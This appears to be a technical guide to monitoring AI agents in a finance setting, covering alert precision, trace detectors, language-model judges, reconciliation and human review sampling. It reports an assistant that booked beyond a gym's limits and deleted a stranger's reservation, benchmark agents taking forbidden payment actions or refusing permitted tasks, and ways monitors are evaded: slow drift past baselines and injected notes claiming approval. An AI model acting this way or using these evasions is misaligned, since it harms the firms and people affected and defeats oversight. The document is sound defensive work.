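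The notes emphasize the ratio of about 60,000 prompts per alert. A small team can keep up with that many alerts, which is valuable, but the ratio doesn't measure precision (the proportion of alerts that were real) or how many attacks the system missed. A program that picked 30 sessions at random every day would have the same ratio. The speakers also recommended tuning a system until it produces the desired number of alerts, so a low number is partly a choice. At the time of the talk, Salesforce was still working out how to mark past alerts as right or wrong.

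### Why rare harm produces mostly false alerts

Precision is hard to achieve when harm is rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of the invented firm's invoices involves a harmful action. At 2,000 invoices a day, that is 0.2 a day, or one every five days. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the harmful cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises 0.18 true alerts and about 20 false ones, so its precision is 0.18 / 20.18, or roughly 0.9%.

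If each alert takes ten minutes to check, an analyst spends more than three hours a day on alerts. The analyst finds a real problem about once every five and a half days, after about 110 false alarms, so alert fatigue is likely.

The general formula is:

precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of cases that are harmful, d the share of harmful cases detected, and f the share of harmless cases flagged. When p is very small, precision depends mainly on f. Even perfect detection would raise precision only to about 1% in this example. The next table holds detection at 90% and varies the false-alert rate.

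| False-alert rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 0.18 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 20 | 0.18 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.18 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 50% |

For half the alerts to be real, the detector can flag only about one in 11,000 harmless invoices. To be 95% confident that the rate is this low, the firm would need to run around 33,000 invoices it knows to be harmless, or 17 days' work, through the detector without a single false alert.

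Published tests rarely resemble these conditions. Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 evaluations and found that, in tests that mixed harmless cases with attacks or other anomalies, the anomalous cases made up between 16% and 86% of the total. They then recalculated the results of their own detectors, assuming that 2% of sessions are attacks. One detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless run 87.9% of the time, a respectable result. But at its working threshold it flagged 19.2% of the harmless runs, so its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If one case in 1,000 were an attack, precision would be 0.4%.

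Precision also depends on the kind of harmless cases the detector checks. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs designed to look suspicious. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all designed to look suspicious. A firm whose honest suppliers often change banks, correct invoices and ask for urgent payment has many harmless cases that look suspicious.

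Applying the detector to fewer cases can raise its precision. Suppose all the harm comes through changed bank accounts, of which the firm has five a day. The 0.2 harmful cases a day are then among five cases instead of 2,000, so one change in 25 is harmful. With the same 90% detection and 1% false alerts, the detector would raise about 0.05 false alerts a day for every 0.18 true ones, a precision of 79%. The rule that selects account changes filters out most of the harmless cases before the detector runs. With only five changes a day, a clerk could instead phone the supplier about each one, as recommended in the risk map.

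This may be partly why experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said that human-written signatures for known threats have historically worked better than general anomaly alerts. The firm will probably get more from a few precise rules about money than from a sophisticated anomaly score for all 2,000 invoices. Baselines are still useful for detecting harm that no rule covers, if someone has time to review the alerts. Those with low scores can go to a weekly review instead of paging an analyst.

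### Profiling sequences of tool calls

The order of an agent's steps may be more regular than their number, but measures of volume don't capture it. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns this order from past traces. It sorts tools into levels according to when normal runs use them, and tools on the same level can swap places without causing an alert. It then cuts each trace into short paths, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each path normally occurs. In a clinic, for example, a referral to orthopaedics follows pain in the knee or the arm.

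TraceAegis checks a new trace in two steps. If the trace contains a path that has never appeared before, the program flags the trace. If all the paths are familiar, a language model compares their contents with the learned conditions. For example, if an agent sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry, the trace would pass the first check but should fail the second. The method needs only the tool calls, their results and their order, so it works from a gateway's records.

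Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to departments and one that submits purchase requests. They produced 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. With GPT-OSS-120B as the language model, TraceAegis caught 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing traces, and 94% of its alerts were correct. The same model without TraceAegis caught 49% of the abnormal traces.

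The check for unfamiliar sequences was more reliable than the check for wrong content. TraceAegis caught all 150 purchasing traces with an unfamiliar sequence, whichever of five language models it used. When the sequence was familiar but the content was wrong, such as a service request sent to the equipment division, it caught between 64 and 130 of 150, depending on the model.

In a further test at a technology company, an internal team attacked a working agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. One attack made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such altered sequences, or 94.3%. The paper labels this detection rate "accuracy", but its account of the test gives no count of false alerts.

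The 94% precision in the purchasing test would not carry over to a real firm either. Abbasi and colleagues note that about half the test traces were anomalies. Combined with the published results, that share implies that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless traces. At 2,000 invoices a day, that rate would produce about 120 false alerts daily, compared with about one true alert every five days.

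Other trace-based detectors have similar problems. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites one, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that flagged two-thirds of harmless data. It also notes that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario, so a firm with 40 different agents would need 40 profiles.

For the invoice agent, this kind of profile would catch a run that approved a payment without reading the delivery note. It would probably not catch the fraudulent change of bank account, because that run makes the same five tool calls in the same order as an honest change and also meets the learned condition that the invoice mentions a new account.

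### When normal behaviour changes

A baseline describes an agent's past behavior, but firms keep changing their agents. After a model update, the invoice agent might start to read each purchase order twice or check the delivery note first. Calls to a new tool have no history to compare against. Workloads also change at the end of the quarter or after the firm buys a competitor. In each case, the software may flag most of the agent's work even though nothing is wrong.

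Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect of unfamiliar tools by hiding tool names from detectors that had learned to use those names. With every name hidden, one detector's false-alert rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. The rate for another, a neural network that reads the sequence of calls, rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. At the invented firm, that would mean well over 1,000 false alerts a day. Once about half the tools were new, the more elaborate detectors no longer outperformed a simple one that ignores tool names. A version of the neural network trained with some names randomly hidden had a false-alert rate of only 5.3% to 7%.

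Detectors can perform even worse when moved to a different setting. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift distinguished attacks from harmless runs in AgentDojo better than chance, including those that had been nearly perfect on AgentDrift. Much of what they had learned was how the AgentDrift data was generated. A firm that buys a ready-trained detector should therefore test it on its own agents' traces before relying on it.

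Research offers little guidance on change over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on testing and assuring agents, and only 14 dealt mainly with whether results stay valid over time. In practice, a firm can treat each new model version as a new agent. Before the switch, it can run a few thousand old invoices through the new version in a test system and build a provisional baseline from the traces. The fixed rules and the payment cap stay in force throughout because they don't depend on the baseline.

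Updating the baseline automatically is easier, but a patient attacker can exploit it. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) notes that statistical baselines can lose sensitivity when abnormal behaviour persists, because it gradually becomes part of the norm. For example, the agent that reads 40 supplier records an hour might have a baseline covering the previous 14 days. If an attacker raises its hourly rate by one record each day, the 14-day average lags the current rate by only 7.5 records, so a typical hour has a deviation score of less than 1. After 50 days the agent is reading 90 records an hour without having triggered an alert, although the same rate scored 5 when the increase was sudden.

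Keeping the old baseline as a fixed reference would expose this. The agent's score, measured against the day-one figures, passes 3 after about 30 days. The firm should replace the reference only when somebody has reviewed the change and can explain it. That review takes people who know the business, and *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) lists the manual effort of maintaining such models among the reasons behaviour analytics is hard to run on a large scale.

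None of this helps with an agent that was harmful from its first day. Suppose the developer who set up the supplier-enquiry agent made it send a copy of every record it reads to an outside address. The software learns that one outside message per record is normal, and would raise an alert only if the copying stopped. The same happens with an honest mistake in the instructions, such as one that has always made the invoice agent take missing account numbers from old emails.

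Comparing the agent with similar ones can reveal such a fault, unless they all came from the same template. A better check is to compare its traces from the first days with what it is supposed to do. Its inventory entry lists the tools and data it needs, and none of them involves an outside address. Someone who knows the process should read a sample of those traces before the software learns from them.

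## Using language models to review agent traces

Suppose the packaging supplier delivers 7,600 of the 8,000 boxes that the invented firm ordered, but still bills the full €4,000. The supplier claims by email that the contract requires full payment if less than 10% of an order is missing. The invoice agent reads the supplier's record, the purchase order and the delivery note. It writes that the contract allows full payment for small shortfalls, and approves €4,000. But under the contract, the firm pays only for boxes it receives, so it has overpaid by €200.

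The agent had permission for every action. The amount didn't exceed the purchase order, the money went to a confirmed account, and the tool calls came in the usual order, so the rules and baselines described so far would probably raise no alert. The firm could add a rule for short deliveries, but contracts differ in how they treat these, and a supplier can invent many other excuses. Catching this kind of mistake requires comparing the agent's reason with the contract. A language-model monitor, which researchers often call a judge, can do this. It reads another agent's trace and judges whether that agent's actions are acceptable.

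### What the monitor reads and returns

The monitor receives the trace, a list of questions and any other material it needs to answer them. Here that material must include the contract, which the invoice agent has no tool for reading. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes cases like this one, where an action looks right given everything the agent can see but breaks a policy because of a fact it can't see. A monitor that receives only the trace will miss the same fact.

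Narrow questions work better than a general one such as "Was this payment acceptable?", which leaves the model to decide what matters. The monitor should answer in a fixed format so that other software can act on the verdict. For the short delivery, it might return this invented answer:

| Field | Monitor's answer |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the agent's reason for the payment agree with the contract? |
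| Verdict | No |
| Step | Approval of €4,000 |
| Evidence | The agent wrote that the contract allows full payment for small shortfalls; clause 6 limits payment to boxes received |
| Next step | Hold the payment and send the case to a clerk |

A rule produces the same result every time its condition is met, and a deviation score only measures how far activity departs from the past. The monitor's verdict is an interpretation, so it can account for an excuse that nobody foresaw, but it can also be wrong even when the monitor has all the facts. The clerk should check the quoted clause, because the monitor's explanation is no more reliable than an agent's written reasoning.

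How well a monitor detects faults depends heavily on what it reads. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on a simulated refund desk, using 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one planted fault each. A monitor that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but also 33% of the correct ones. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as a refund without an eligibility check, left the reply unchanged. The monitor flagged those runs exactly as often as the correct runs they were made from, so it did not detect these faults.

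The same model did much better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the correct runs. But it missed most of the 50 runs in which the reply contained an invented promise, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". It caught one wording all eight times it appeared, but the other three wordings only once in 42 runs. Asking separately whether the records support each statement in the reply might help, though Mohammadi did not test this.

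### TrajAD and its planted faults

To train or test a monitor, researchers need many faulty traces with the fault marked. For *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such traces from correct ones. They started with 37,625 recorded runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks, and kept the 34,436 that passed a model's check. In each run they inserted a fault at a chosen step, preferably in the middle, and had a strong language model write a plausible continuation. Because they had chosen the step, nobody had to read the trace to find the fault.

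The faults were of three kinds. In some runs the agent reasoned wrongly or called a tool with the wrong values. In others it reached the right result but wasted steps on loops and detours. In the rest it carried on with a task that was impossible or already finished. The method produced 31,742 faulty traces, each paired with its correct original. Human reviewers checked a sample of 500 and agreed with the labeled kind of fault in 96.2% of cases and with the marked step in 94.5%.

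The four general-purpose models that the team tested did poorly on these traces, scoring between 31% and 70% on F1, which falls with both missed faults and false alarms. They were far worse at locating faults, naming the right step and roughly describing what was wrong in only 3% to 9% of cases. Requiring a description matters because models could score about 71.5% on location from step numbers alone, often by guessing.

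The team then trained one of the four, Qwen3-4B, on the new traces to make a detector called TrajAD. Training raised the model's F1 from 70.4% to 81.8% and its location score from 5.5% to 53.8%. In another test, the team left the simulated physical tasks out of the training. The detector found faults in those tasks almost as well as a version trained on them (F1 of 83.1% against 83.8%), but it was worse at locating them (38.3% against 52.5%).

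Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models do not solve the problem. Their evidence is weak because the largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and a firm would probably buy a much larger one. Half the test traces were faulty, so the results are also a poor guide to precision where faults are rare.

None of TrajAD's tasks comes from a business process. Some of the planted faults have counterparts at the invoice firm, such as a wrong account number or a purchase order the agent reads twice. But a wrong value in a tool call is different from a plausible excuse in a supplier's email.

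To compare planted faults with an agent's own, Mohammadi had a language model run the refund desk for 60 cases. Thirteen runs were faulty, all because the agent stopped too early, usually when it should have passed the case to a person. The step-checking monitor had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops, but it caught only 6 of these 13. The seven it missed ended with a reply that read like a proper resolution, which none of the planted ones did. The sample is small, and the same model ran both the agent and the monitor. Still, a firm shouldn't expect its monitor to do as well on real faults as on planted ones.

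### Tests on customer-service work

Some newer tests are closer to office work. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 customer-service tasks for banks, insurers, telephone companies and other regulated organisations. In one task, a customer disputes a bank payment, and the agent has to explain that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it. An agent that leaves this out still files the same dispute, so the final record doesn't show the omission. Fixed rules check permissions and the order of events, while a language model checks meaning, such as whether the agent made misleading promises.

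Seven models produced 840 runs. In 466 of them, the agent reached the right result but failed the process checks. The language model alone caught 329 of these failures, the rules alone caught 38, and both caught 99. Using only rules would therefore have missed 71% of these failures, and using only the language model would have missed 8%. These figures exclude failures that both missed. IT Brew quotes Gartner analyst Meghan Hollis, who sees value in "guardian agents" that likewise combine AI-based and fixed checks.

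The CXBench monitor agreed with a human expert on 88% of 120 traces. The published rates imply that it passed 33 traces, including 10 that the expert failed, and flagged 4 of the 27 that the expert considered compliant. If it wrongly flagged the same share of the invented firm's invoices, clerks would get nearly 300 false alerts a day. The team also used these traces to refine the monitor, so it might do worse on new ones.

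In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted violations in 318 simulated contact-centre conversations for airlines, healthcare providers and insurers. GPT-5, a model from 2025, recognised between 78% and 84% of the violations, depending on the industry. The team reviewed the model's errors and found that it was often too strict with compliant replies, for example rejecting acceptable paraphrases because the wording wasn't exact. It was also often too lenient with actual violations, for example accepting an agent that kept talking to a customer instead of transferring the call to a person.

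The team deliberately chose violations that another model had missed, so ordinary violations should be easier to find. Newer models may also do better. As with TrajAD, training helped. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained only on airline conversations, found 87% to 89% of the violations across all three industries.

A monitor can also detect a problem without anyone finding out. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used generated test conversations to study an ordering agent deployed for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220, the monitor had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmations or the contents of the cart. But its form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and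 it filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. The gate did not use the scores for these categories and responded only to technical failures and a few fixed checks.

The invoice firm can avoid this by giving the monitor a category for each harm on the risk map and deciding in advance who receives each kind of verdict.

### Before an action, during a run or afterwards

A monitor that checks a tool call before the software carries it out can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for the verdict. Mohammadi's step-checking monitor took about 10 seconds per trace on a single workstation, and those traces were short. That delay is acceptable for a supplier payment, but a customer in a chat may not want to wait that long. The monitor also blocks legitimate work when it wrongly flags a call. Because of the delays and wrongly blocked calls, this kind of review is best kept for the critical actions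 on the risk map.

TrajAD is meant for review during a run. It checks the trace at regular intervals, stops the agent when it finds a fault and returns it to the step before the fault. Going back works well for a draft document but not for a payment that has already left the bank. Repeated checks also use more tokens, because each one covers the whole trace so far. If a trace grows evenly to 20,000 tokens over five steps, a check after every step reads 4,000 + 8,000 + 12,000 + 16,000 + 20,000 = 60,000 tokens, three times as many as one check at the end. Prompt caching, which reuses computation from earlier checks, reduces the extra computation. Review during a run makes most sense for agents that work for hours. The invoice run shown earlier took only 11 seconds, so a 10-second check would be of little use.

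A monitor that runs after the agent has acted can read the whole trace, including the result, without slowing the agent, but the harm may already have happened. The invented firm could largely avoid this by letting the agent approve payments all day and sending them to the bank in one batch each evening. The monitor would then have hours to review a payment before any money moved. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for AI models, OpenAI also sometimes runs its safety checks separately from the reply so that users don't have to wait.

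### What model-based review costs

The trace of one invoice case is about 78 KB, or roughly 20,000 tokens, without the repeated standing instructions, so the firm's 2,000 traces a day contain about 40 million tokens. At an assumed $2 per million input tokens, reading every trace once costs $80 a day, or about $29,000 a year. If rules first select 5% of the cases, the monitor reads 100 traces a day for $4.

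Mohammadi's step-checking monitor wrote 391 tokens per verdict on average. At an assumed $10 per million output tokens, 2,000 verdicts of that length a day would add about $8 to the daily cost of monitoring.

Full review costs about 4 cents per invoice, which is very little for payments averaging €4,000. False alerts are a better reason than cost to review selectively. At the 1% false-alert rate assumed earlier, reading only the selected 5% would cut false alerts from about 20 a day to one. But the monitor would miss any problem in the other 95%. It would review the short delivery only if a rule selected cases where the delivery note and the order differ. To look for problems that the rules do not select, the firm could add 20 randomly chosen traces a day for another 80 cents.

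Srikumar and Nguyen describe a fall in overhead from 23% to about 1%. The fall came with a new version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* confirms it, so the 23% figure is out of date.

Most firms could not copy the new version because its first stage reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text), which customers who buy access to a model normally cannot see. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also describes an intermediate version that is a better guide because both of its stages read text. A small classifier screened all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a second classifier that used roughly three times as much compute. The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the total compute because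 it had to read everything.

With the same proportions, the invented firm would pay about $35 a day: $27 for the first reading and $8 for the second. That is less than half the cost of full review, but almost nine times the cost of selecting cases with rules. The classifiers look for content such as instructions for making weapons, so their low error rates don't show how well a monitor would judge invoices.

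More demanding review is still expensive. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI monitors all tool-using work by its GPT-6 Astra model outside the company for signs of misalignment and describes the computing cost as significant.

### Inconsistent verdicts, shared errors and hostile text

A monitor may judge the same trace differently on different days. When Mohammadi retested the reply-only monitor after an update to the software that runs the model, its verdict stayed the same for only 289 of 400 traces, compared with 392 for the step-checking monitor. Taking the majority of several verdicts may not improve accuracy. Using three verdicts tripled the cost without a measurable gain, largely because all three tended to miss the same faults.

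*BabelJudge* (2026) warns that language-model monitors comparing two traces may prefer the longer one or overlook a wrong value that the agent passed to a tool. Ordinary software can do some checks, such as comparing two account numbers, more cheaply and reliably.

The monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent. If both use the same model, the supplier's false claim about the contract could mislead both. Using a different model is a sensible precaution, but the two may share much of their training text. If each of two models misses 10% of faults, only 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same faults. The firm can measure this overlap by giving both models the same set of known faults and counting how many both miss.

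Agreement between models does not prove accuracy either. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra as the monitor, the overall verdict stayed the same for 92% of 720 traces. Both models come from OpenAI, and some of the agreement came from the fixed rules, which were the same for both.

Prompt injection can also affect the monitor, because the trace contains whatever the agent read. An attacker who emails the agent an instruction to redirect a payment could add a note telling any reviewer that the finance director has already approved it. Marking the email as untrusted is not a reliable defence. It is safer to leave the email out and give the monitor only the tool calls, the agent's stated reason and the firm's own records. In the short-delivery case, these would be enough to find the contradiction with the contract. But the agent's stated reason can still repeat hostile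 text, and without the email the monitor could not tell where the false claim came from. The firm could keep the email for a second review of flagged cases.

The monitor should also have no tools, so that an attacker who manipulates it can only cause a wrong verdict. Because a favourable verdict could be the result of manipulation, it should never override a fixed rule or the payment cap.

### Calibrating the monitor against people

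Before relying on a monitor, the firm needs to compare its verdicts with those of people who know the work, because the two can differ widely. In *PROBE* (2026), two of its authors agreed on 207 judgments about whether an agent had broken a policy. They found violations in 20% of these cases, while the monitor reported violations in 77%. The monitor missed only four violations, but 121 of its alerts were false, so only about a quarter were correct. For one policy that the paper classes as critical, every alert was false.

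Human reviewers also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently review 80 conversations. The two agreed on 90%, but one found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had overlooked a real defect. At the invoice firm, two clerks should therefore label each trace without seeing the monitor's verdict, then discuss any traces they labelled differently.

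Each trace's label should reflect what the agent did in that run, because an agent may avoid the violation a test case was designed to provoke, or commit one in a case designed to be safe. Wu and Gong manually reviewed 600 traces and changed 32 labels they had originally assigned according to the test case.

The sample needs to include traces that the monitor passed, because otherwise the firm won't see what the monitor missed. Real harm is rare, so the firm will also have to add known past errors and planted faults. Each trace with a planted fault should be paired with the correct original, so that the firm can tell whether the monitor reacted to the fault or would have flagged the case anyway. Clerks can use one set of traces to improve the questions, but they need to measure the result on a second set that nobody has used for this.

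The measured rates can also correct the monitor's count of problems. Zhang and colleagues use an established formula for this, which in the notation of the previous section is:

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

Here q is the share of cases that the monitor flags. As before, p is the share that are faulty, d the detection rate and f the false-alert rate. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of invoices, catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 3% of the sound ones. Then p = 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3%. The monitor would flag 100 invoices a day, but the firm would have only about 46 faulty ones.

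The formula fails if the monitor flags nothing, as in the 100 coffee orders, because there is no count to correct. The rates it uses can also change when the provider updates the model or the firm rewrites a question, so the clerks should repeat the comparison each time.

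## Checking the business results of agents' work

A payment can comply with every rule, fit the agent's baseline and raise no alert from the language-model monitor, yet go to the wrong supplier. Those checks compare the agent's actions with its permissions, its usual behavior and its stated reasons. Whether the result is right also depends on facts outside the trace, such as who delivered the goods and who owns the bank account. The process owner therefore has to compare the results with records the agent did not produce.

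### Wrong results without a security alert

In April 2026, a man in Melbourne asked his AI assistant to book him into a popular Pilates class. A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, a Romanian report based on BBC coverage, identifies the assistant as OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It booked classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Later, the man was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether he could move up. The assistant cancelled the first person's place on the list, told the man he was now third, and could not undo the change. When the case became public in August, the Australian Signals Directorate linked it to its earlier warning about specification gaming.

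IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the gym's website showed members limits that the underlying system did not enforce, and that nothing checked whether a cancellation came from the member who held the place. The gym's software would not have raised an alert, and a count of completed tasks would have shown two successes. The gym could have found the problem by comparing each cancellation with a request from the member concerned and searching for bookings outside the permitted period.

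Accounts payable has similar failures. *TRACE* (2026) describes a case in which an agent receives a $45,000 invoice. The agent's instructions treat invoices below $50,000 as routine, but the company has since lowered the threshold for a purchasing review to $25,000. The supplier's record shows that its invoices need this review, and the purchase order lists the approval as pending. The agent notes that the amounts match and passes the invoice.

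Wrong refusals are harder to notice, because refusing a customer or supplier leaves records unchanged. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 12 current models on pairs of office tasks. In one pair, a supervisor asks an agent to approve a payment of 86,400. A notice lowers the supervisor's limit from 100,000 to 50,000, but it has taken effect in only one version, where the payment is therefore forbidden. Across all tasks, the models took a prohibited action in 12% of the forbidden versions and failed to complete 9.6% of the permitted ones. GPT-6 Astra took prohibited actions in less than 1% of cases but failed to complete 15.8% of the permitted tasks. A security team would see only the rate of prohibited actions. The researchers had removed a safeguard from each simulated company so that prohibited actions could succeed, so the rates do not predict how often a well-protected firm would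 suffer harm.

### Reconciliation with independent records

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same business activity from different sources and explaining every difference. The invoice agent already compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, which accountants call three-way matching. The agent's note that everything matched doesn't prove that it did, but repeating the comparison can expose a mistake.

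*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) analyses which faults different checkers would catch in a similar agent. It argues that a checker from a different vendor, with different tools, would be certain to catch one of these faults, a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. This conclusion is based on reasoning rather than testing, and it holds only if the checker has accurate records to compare.

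| Independent record | What it can reveal at the invoice firm | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks' list of confirmed accounts | A payment to an account nobody confirmed | Same day |
| Bank statement | A payment without an approval, or for a different amount | One day |
| Warehouse count of goods received | Payment for missing goods, or two payments for one delivery | Several days |
| Supplier's statement of account | A payment that never reached the supplier, or a wrongly refused invoice | Up to a month |

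Suppose the agent approves 2,000 payments worth €8,000,000 and the bank statement shows 2,001 payments worth €8,004,000. One payment has no approval, and a clerk can find it in minutes. But equal totals wouldn't show that the money went to the right accounts, because €4,000 sent to a thief adds as much to the total as €4,000 sent to a supplier. The software has to match every payment to its approval, including the account number.

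It should also add up all payments against each purchase order and compare the sum with the value of the goods received. This catches a duplicate payment even if the second invoice has a new number and a new payee. In the short-delivery case, it would show €4,000 paid for boxes worth €3,800, and a clerk could look up the contract.

*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) explains why the firm needs records from both before and after a payment. A bank receipt doesn't prove that anyone authorised the payment, and an approval doesn't prove that the money arrived.

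### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means no single worker controls a transaction from start to finish. In a traditional finance department, one clerk maintains supplier records, another approves invoices and a third reconciles the bank statement, so a thief needs an accomplice. The invoice agent removes this protection because it can change a supplier's account details and then pay that account.

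Giving the two jobs to two agents only partly restores it, because agents that share a model and read the same email can make the same mistake. It is safer to have a clerk confirm new accounts.

An agent can undo even that separation if it becomes a "confused deputy", using its own permissions to do something the requester isn't allowed to do. For example, if Anna may confirm new accounts but not approve payments, and the agent approves a payment at her request, she controls both steps. A nightly check could list every payment requested by the same person who confirmed the account. Whoever reconciles the bank statement should not be able to confirm accounts or approve payments.

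The Australian Government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to make a person accountable for AI agents' decisions, and suggests doing so even when an agent decides on its own over several steps.

### Rebuilding the process from event records

Process mining reconstructs the order in which work actually happened. For each event, the software needs a case number, the name of the step and the time. It sorts the events by case and time, groups cases that followed the same path, and compares those paths with the intended process.

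A profile of the agent's tool calls covers only the agent's run. Process mining also includes what the warehouse, the clerks and the bank did before and afterwards. The invented firm might follow all 2,000 invoices from one day until payment and find these paths:

| Path | Invoices | What the process owner should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Goods received, invoice matched, approved, paid | 1,880 | Nothing, unless a sample shows errors |
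| As above, but a clerk resolved a mismatch before approval | 100 | Do the same suppliers cause most of the mismatches? |
| Approved before the warehouse recorded the goods | 14 | Did the goods arrive, and was the record merely late? |
| Refused, sent again with new wording, approved | 6 | Did anything change except the wording? |

The last path is rare but deserves attention, because a supplier that can resubmit an invoice without limit can find out which excuse the agent accepts.

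Process mining that groups events by invoice number would separate an account change from a payment on a later invoice, as would a rule that searches one trace at a time. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (2026), a research agenda for process mining with agents, discusses object-centric logs, which link one event to several business objects. Such a log would link the account change to the invoice, the supplier and the bank account, and would show the later payment alongside it. Process mining still cannot replace reconciliation, because a wrong account number entered at the expected step produces a normal sequence of events.

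### Overrides, reversals and complaints

Some errors become visible only when somebody corrects them. The process owner can count how often clerks override the agent's decision, how often the firm reverses a payment, and how often a supplier successfully disputes a refusal.

If the firm normally reverses 1% of payments, it will have about 20 reversals a day, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. More than 33 in a day would be three standard deviations above normal and worth investigating. A rise from 1% to 1.2% would mean only 24 a day, which is within normal daily variation. But over 30 days it would add up to 720 reversals instead of 600, almost five standard deviations above normal. The firm should therefore watch both the daily and the monthly figures.

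A falling override rate may mean that the agent has improved or that the clerks have stopped checking. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in each reviewer's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. The study did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, so it cannot rule out that the code improved.

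### How many cases to review

People still have to examine some cases in full, because reconciliation and trend measures miss errors that cause no mismatch or complaint. The sample size limits what they can conclude.

If each invoice has a probability p of being wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen invoices contain no error is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

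(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

| Random cases reviewed without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong invoices a day at that rate | Review time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 | 2,500 hours |

Even if reviewers find no errors in 300 cases, the firm could still be making 20 wrong payments a day, worth €80,000. If they find one error, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 1.6%.

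Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 cases, the chance of finding it in a sample of 300 is 1 − 0.9999^300, or about 3%. At the invented firm, such a failure would happen every five days on average. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, clerks would have to review about 30,000 invoices, which is every invoice for 15 days.

### Weighting the sample by value and risk

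The firm can use its reviewers' time better by grouping invoices by risk and reviewing more of the riskier ones. In the hypothetical example below, clerks spend five hours a day reviewing 60 invoices.

| Group | Invoices a day | Total value | Reviewed each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly changed bank account | 5 | €20,000 | 5 |
| Other invoices above €50,000 | 20 | €2 million | 20 |
| Other invoices from €5,000 to €50,000 | 300 | €3.9 million | 20 |
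| Other invoices below €5,000 | 1,675 | €2.08 million | 15 |

These 60 reviews cover about 29% of the money, while 60 invoices chosen at random from the whole day would cover 3% on average. The clerks still have to choose at random within each group, or the agent's errors could build up in the kinds of invoices they tend to skip.

To estimate the overall error rate, the firm has to correct for the different review rates. Suppose that over 30 days the clerks find 3 errors in the first group, 12 in the second, 6 in the third and 3 in the last. They reviewed one in 15 invoices in the third group, so each error stands for 15. In the last group, each stands for about 112. The estimate is 3 + 12 + 90 + 335 = 440 errors among 60,000 invoices, or 0.73%. Dividing the 24 errors by the 1,800 reviews would give 1.33%, nearly twice as much. The estimate is still rough, because the three small invoices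 with errors in the last group account for most of it.

Refused invoices need their own group, since no money moves and a sample weighted by value would leave them out. Invoices with missing documents also need a separate group. In a separate experiment with six models, Zhao and Lin hid the records that showed whether an action was permitted. The models went ahead in 10.3% of those runs, compared with 3.5% when the records clearly withheld permission. Four privacy tasks produced 61 of the 100 violations, and in the other tasks the difference was too small to be certain, so a firm should check whether its own agent has this weakness.

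Choosing the right cases for human review can save work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

### How well people catch an agent's errors

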